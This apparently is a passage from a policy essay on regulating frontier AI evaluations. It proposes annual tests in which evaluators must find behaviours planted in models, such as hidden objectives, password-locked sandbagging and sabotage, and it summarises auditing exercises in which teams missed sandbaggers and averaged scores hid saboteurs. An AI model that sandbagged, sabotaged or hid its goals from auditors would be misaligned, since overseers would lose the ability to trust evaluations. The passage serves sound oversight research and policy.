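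Detailed rules are the main alternative. Schuett and colleagues suggest that such rules might specify permitted training procedures, list capabilities that no model may have, or cap the computing power used in training. They would favour this approach if adequate safety measures existed, if people outside the companies could improve them equally well, and if legal certainty were a priority. American nuclear regulation is a discouraging precedent. It began with specific requirements, but these failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and came to seem too burdensome. From the 1990s it moved towards principles. Nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, unlike AI regulators, who know less.

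A licensing requirement takes less knowledge to write. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky systems, and that access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. A regulator could easily prove that a company had trained a model without a licence. It would still have to decide who gets one, and "safe enough" would be as vague a standard for that decision as it would be in court, but the applicant would have to argue that it met the standard before training began.

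California and New York require developers to write a plan and follow it. American pollution-planning laws suggest that such duties can change conduct, but developers choose how much to promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for outside vetting of its evaluation protocols, because it sought outside input only "as deemed appropriate". The paper recommended that the company make vetting compulsory, name the organisations and set criteria for their expertise. A legislature could require the same of every plan.

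A law can also require an outcome and leave the method open. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies could require models to reach a certain level of robustness against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. This works if someone can measure the outcome before anyone is hurt. A regulator can count how many of 1,000 known jailbreaks succeed, but it cannot wait to see whether a model contributes to 50 deaths, so it has to measure something else in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that the thresholds that decide which developers a law covers also have to be a compromise between what matters and what people can measure.

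Liability after harm needs no regulator. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, argues that developers should pay for harm even when they were not careless, and should pay punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. The punitive damages address a problem that the economist Steven Shavell analysed in the 1980s, that a company has too little reason to prevent harm it could never fully pay for. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who knows the model best. But a court needs an accident, a victim and proof of what caused the harm, and a catastrophe may happen without a smaller accident before it.

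Lawmakers can combine these approaches. Connecticut's 2026 law, for example, sets up a pilot in which approved organisations assess AI systems against standards set by the state. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in a civil case.

### One clause in four versions

Suppose a law provides that "evaluations shall be carried out by adequately qualified staff", which is close to the Code's wording. A drafter could keep the general word or replace it with one of three more definite requirements:

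- **Credential:** "Each team shall include two holders of a certificate in AI evaluation."
- **Hours:** "Each evaluator shall complete 40 hours of training in AI evaluation every year."
- **Performance test:** "A team may evaluate a model for a given risk only if it has passed the examiner's test for that risk in the past 12 months."

Three imaginary teams want to test whether a new model can break into computer systems. The self-taught team is four programmers without degrees who have repeatedly got models to do things the models' developers thought impossible. The credentialed team has doctorates, publications and certificates, but it gives up on a task after a few failed attempts and so reports models as weaker than they are. The out-of-date team, which also holds certificates, was excellent a year ago but has since worked on other things and does not know the newer ways of giving a model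 tools and time.

A good clause would admit the self-taught team, exclude the credentialed team, and exclude the out-of-date team until it has caught up.

| | Self-taught team | Credentialed team | Out-of-date team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General word** | Probably admitted, after an argument | Admitted | Admitted |
| **Credential** | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted until the certificates expire |
| **Hours** | Admitted after a week's course | Admitted after the course | Admitted after the course, even if it teaches old methods |
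| **Performance test** | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded if the test is current |

A credential requirement is the easiest version to enforce, but it gives the wrong result for all three teams. The general word "qualified" would let a regulator object to the credentialed team, but the regulator would have to persuade a judge that people with doctorates in the field were not qualified. Under the performance test, the inspector only has to check whether the team passed.

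If the examiner reuses last year's cases, the out-of-date team passes, and the test has become a credential. A certificate that lasts too long has the same weakness. Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential and cite a privacy certificate that holders must renew every two years. Two years is probably too long for AI evaluation.

Their credential could avoid the mistakes in the table, because they also want evaluators to prove their skills in independent proficiency tests. The self-taught team could earn a certificate that depended on such a test. But they report that nobody has yet set the criteria for certifying AI evaluators or created a body to do it.

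### Testing evaluators with planted behaviours

An examiner can adapt the medical laboratories' test for AI evaluators by training a hidden behaviour into an ordinary model. The examiner can also train a model to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password, then use the password to prove what ability the evaluators should have found. The evaluators receive the altered models mixed with clean ones and have to work out which are which.

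Researchers have run several exercises of this kind to test auditing methods. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had a team look for models that were "sandbagging", or hiding what they can do. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI auditor instead of people.

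| Exercise | Task | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Find one model's hidden objective | Three teams had the model's internals and training data; one could only query it | The three succeeded; the fourth failed |
| Taylor and colleagues | Sort five models, two of them sandbagging | Queries and internals for 160 person-hours | One of five right |
| | The same five models | 80 more hours, with permission to train the models | Two of five right |
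| Treutlein and colleagues | Sort five models, three of them saboteurs | One person with an AI auditor's transcripts, for two hours | Five of five right |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Identify the hidden behaviour in each of 56 models | Chat only | Found in 35.5% of attempts |
| | The same 56 models | Chat and the best extra tool | Found in 58% of attempts |

The team in the sandbagging exercise did worse than a coin toss, which would sort two or three of the five models correctly on average, although the exercise came from specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. In the first phase, the team flagged all three clean models. It also wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The exercise had too few teams and models to give a reliable failure rate, but it shows that a qualified team with four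 weeks of working time can be confidently wrong.

The perfect score in the sabotage exercise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had not trained those models to hide. The human auditor was also one of the paper's authors and plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. The AI auditor's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was lost in the averages across about 2,100 transcripts until a person read the highest-scoring ones. A developer allowed by law to rely on summary scores alone would have missed two models whose sabotage was barely concealed.

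Results also depend heavily on how the examiner prepared the models. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51% for the easiest kind of model and 22% for the hardest, and tools that helped with easy models often made the auditor worse on hard ones. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one method found the compromised model every time, but it used hints from the team that planted the behaviour. An examiner has to fix the difficulty and the hints in advance, or two teams that both pass may have very different skills.

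A fair test should also give a team the access it will have in its real work, and no more, because access can affect the results. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports scores for lie detectors trained for language models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that could not see inside the model scored 0.90 after learning from 3,000 conversations. Detectors that could see one internal layer scored 0.92 after only 100 conversations, and 0.98 after 3,000. In AuditBench, however, tools that read a model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools, because the auditor often could not turn what it saw into the right hypothesis.

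The examiner can also make mistakes. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them in its experiments. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in at least half of the situations meant to trigger it, and far more often than an unaltered model did. An evaluator who failed for not finding the planted behaviour in one of the other six would have good grounds for appeal.

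#### How long a test would take

A test with five models is too short to decide who gets a licence. If the pass mark is four out of five, a team that guesses will pass about 19% of the time. With 20 models and a pass mark of 16, a team that guesses will pass less than 1% of the time, and a team that correctly sorts 90% of models will pass about 96% of the time.

The team in the sandbagging exercise had 32 hours per model in the first phase. At that pace, 20 models would take four people four weeks, about as long as the Code's example for a real evaluation. That is long for an annual test, but only a few dozen teams worldwide would need to take it. The examiner could shorten the test by asking teams to name the hidden behaviour, which is much harder to guess than a yes or no answer.

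Each test also needs new models, because people cannot retake a test once they know the answers. Making one can take fairly little training. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in an existing model by training it on 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary.

#### What a pass cannot show

An examiner can plant only dangerous behaviours that someone has already thought of. A team that finds 19 of 20 planted behaviours has shown that it can find those kinds, but the next model's most worrying capability may be of a different kind.

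It is unclear whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect theirs may be easier, because narrow training leaves traces that a gradually emerging behaviour might not. Taylor and colleagues warn that models deliberately trained to hide their abilities may be harder to catch than models that came to do so by accident. Kalkar and colleagues add that an evaluator may apply a method perfectly and still reach a conclusion the method cannot support.

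If a team cannot find a behaviour that someone planted, a regulator has little reason to trust its report that a model is safe. Passing is less informative, so the test is useful for excluding teams but is a poor way to certify that a developer has done enough.

The sandbagging exercise also suggests a requirement that does not depend on detecting sandbagging. When researchers trained the sandbagging models on a single correct example of a task, the models returned to full performance on it. Honest models sometimes improved too, which made the method unreliable for identifying sandbaggers, but that is not a problem for a regulator who wants to know what a model can do. A rule could require developers to do this training before they record a score, and an inspector could check that they had. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that hold back for their own reasons may not respond as well.

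### A fixed minimum with a general duty above it

The objection to rigid rules in the Kalkar reactor case (no relation to the researcher Uma Kalkar) has little force against a minimum with a general duty above it. A drafter can use the performance test as that minimum:

1. Staff who evaluate a model shall be competent to find the capabilities they are testing for.
2. A team is not competent if it has not passed the examiner's test for that risk in the past 12 months.
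3. A pass does not prove competence under paragraph 1.
4. The developer shall record its methods and its reasons for choosing them before testing starts. In a dispute, it shall prove that it could not reasonably have done more.
5. The developer shall keep everything the regulator needs to repeat the evaluation.
6. Official guidance on this clause expires 12 months after publication.

Paragraph 2 excludes the credentialed team, and it also excludes the out-of-date team if the test is current. The regulator can prove a breach by checking a list. Paragraphs 1 and 3 cover cases that the test cannot catch. For example, if a team passes in March but spends only two days on a model in June, the developer cannot defend the evaluation by pointing to the pass.

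The reversed burden of proof in paragraph 4 is taken from British workplace safety law. A frontier developer can bear that burden more easily than a small workshop because it has lawyers and records, and no one else fully knows its model. The duty to write the plan first comes from Kalkar and colleagues, who want evaluators to document and justify any later change. They would also allow an evaluation to end with a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information.

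The records in paragraph 5 would include the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools and the scoring method. AuditBench shows why a regulator might want to repeat an evaluation. When an AI auditor examined a set of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with a better prompting tool. A developer whose single evaluation found no problem may have been lucky or used poor tools, and a written report does not reveal which. If outsiders later get a much higher score from the same model, the regulator could rerun the original evaluation with tools available when the developer ran it and see how much the developer should have found.

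Paragraph 6 should be drafted so that expiry removes only the benefit of following the guidance. Until the guidance expires, following it would help a developer prove its case under paragraph 4. Afterwards, the developer would have to justify its methods without that help, while the duty and the test stayed in force. If the guidance itself disappeared after a year, a slow regulator would leave developers with no detail at all, and such documents can be late, as the EU's AI standards have been. Expiry also puts pressure on the regulator, because developers will demand an update.

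The statute should contain little more than these six paragraphs. Schuett and colleagues point out that legislation usually takes longest to change and that standards bodies can also be slow when they need consensus. The regulator should therefore be able to set the test's content and pass mark.

### Outdated rules, gaming, staff shortages and capture

Rules for AI date quickly, so the clause fixes only things that should age slowly, such as the yearly test and the examiner's independence. But someone has to rewrite the test every year. If the examiner's budget shrinks or its best people leave, the test will become outdated without anyone breaking the law. Publishing the share of teams that pass would give some warning, since a rate that climbs to 100% suggests the test has become too easy or too familiar.

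A related worry is that evaluators will learn only to pass the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Schuett and colleagues cite, met emissions limits in the laboratory and far exceeded them on the road. Similarly, a team of evaluators could learn to spot the traces left by planting a danger in a model, a skill that would be useless against a natural danger. The researchers in the sandbagging exercise guarded against this by training harmless quirks, such as switching between languages, into some of the clean models, so a team could not succeed just by noticing that someone had altered a model.

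Kalkar and colleagues also want examiners to hide test cases in evaluators' ordinary work where feasible, to check whether people perform equally well when they do not know they are being examined. The difference was large for pilots and laboratories. For AI, the developer would probably have to give evaluators an altered version of its own model, which would be possible but awkward just before a release.

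The shortage of experts is harder to solve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts only a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government agencies. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the pool of experts is so small that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical. A performance test helps because an examiner who knows the answers can mark the results quickly, and one examiner could serve several countries. But writing good test cases still takes time from the few experts who could otherwise be evaluating real models.

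The compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would help somewhat. It is modelled partly on the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the review of their products. Developers would pay into the fund, and an independent administrator would choose the evaluators. Part of the money would go to training, proficiency tests and new evaluation firms. This would be better than the present arrangement, in which developers choose their evaluators, but it cannot produce experienced people by 2028, when the Illinois audits begin.

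The remaining objection is that the largest developers may shape the minimum to suit themselves. They employ most of the experts, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a small professional world in which evaluators and company staff share friends and ideas about risk. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like privileges, and tensions over publishing the findings soon followed. Kalkar and colleagues compare how evaluators are paid with how credit rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another.

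The general duty above the minimum partly addresses this problem, because a company gains less from lobbying for an easy test if passing it does not prove compliance. The independent fund removes evaluators' incentive to please the developer who hired them. A ban on evaluators selling advice to the companies they assess, which Kalkar and colleagues borrow from American rules for financial auditors, removes another such incentive. The examiner's staff may still share the industry's assumptions about which dangerous behaviours are worth planting, so the examiner could let outsiders, including security researchers and biologists with no ties to AI companies, propose behaviours for the test.
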